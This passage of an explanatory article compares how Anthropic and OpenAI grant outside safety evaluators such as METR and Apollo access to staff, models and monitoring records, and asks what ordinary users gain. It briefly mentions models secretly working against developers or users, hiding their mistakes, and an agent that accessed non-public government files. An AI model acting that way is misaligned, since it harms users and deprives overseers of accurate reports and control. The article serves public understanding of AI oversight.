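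On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* and Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describe the terms. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) give the terms for Apollo, which studies whether models might secretly work against their developers.

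| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Company computers, office space and roughly the internal systems that Anthropic's own risk assessors use | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records needed for the agreed questions |
| Conversations with staff | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague | Pre-approved staff; OpenAI must be involved before substantive talks with others |
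| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Internal Slack messages, among other things |
| Redactions | Only in narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Comment on redactions | METR may say whether they were justified | Apollo may explain how they affect its conclusions |

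METR's terms at Anthropic are clearly broader. The difference matters most when an employee mentions something that isn't in any document. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions.

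Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of OpenAI's four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read internal Slack. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for these evaluations, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators, and that they can ask to speak to staff who aren't pre-approved.

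The comparison is somewhat too favourable to Anthropic, because only METR has Anthropic's highest level of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit with the lowest level of access, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. OpenAI has spread its evaluators over more subjects. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

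Both companies also choose their own evaluators. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, although Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better. An evaluator that hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient, even if its client can't veto anything it writes.

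### What an ordinary user gains

None of these evaluators will look at the 580-euro booking. They study models and the safeguards of the companies that make them, not the hotel's agent, the marketplace or the firm that built the personal agent. If an evaluator reports that a model often hides its mistakes, a user can avoid agents that run on it, provided the agent's company discloses which model it uses. A favorable report on the model gives the user little evidence that the agent got the dates right.

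The problems these evaluators look for may also be too rare for a single user to care about. If a model secretly worked against its user in one booking out of 100,000 and wasted the full 600 euros each time, the expected loss would be 0.6 cents per booking. Over 100 million bookings, this would happen 1,000 times, but each affected customer would see only their own case.

People who never chose to use an agent may gain more. OpenAI knew for about four weeks that its agent had accessed non-public files on the Australian government portal before telling the agency. METR's terms at Anthropic let it publish findings about incidents, subject to redactions, and Anthropic can't veto publication. An evaluator with the same rights at OpenAI could have made the access public during those four weeks if it had known about it.
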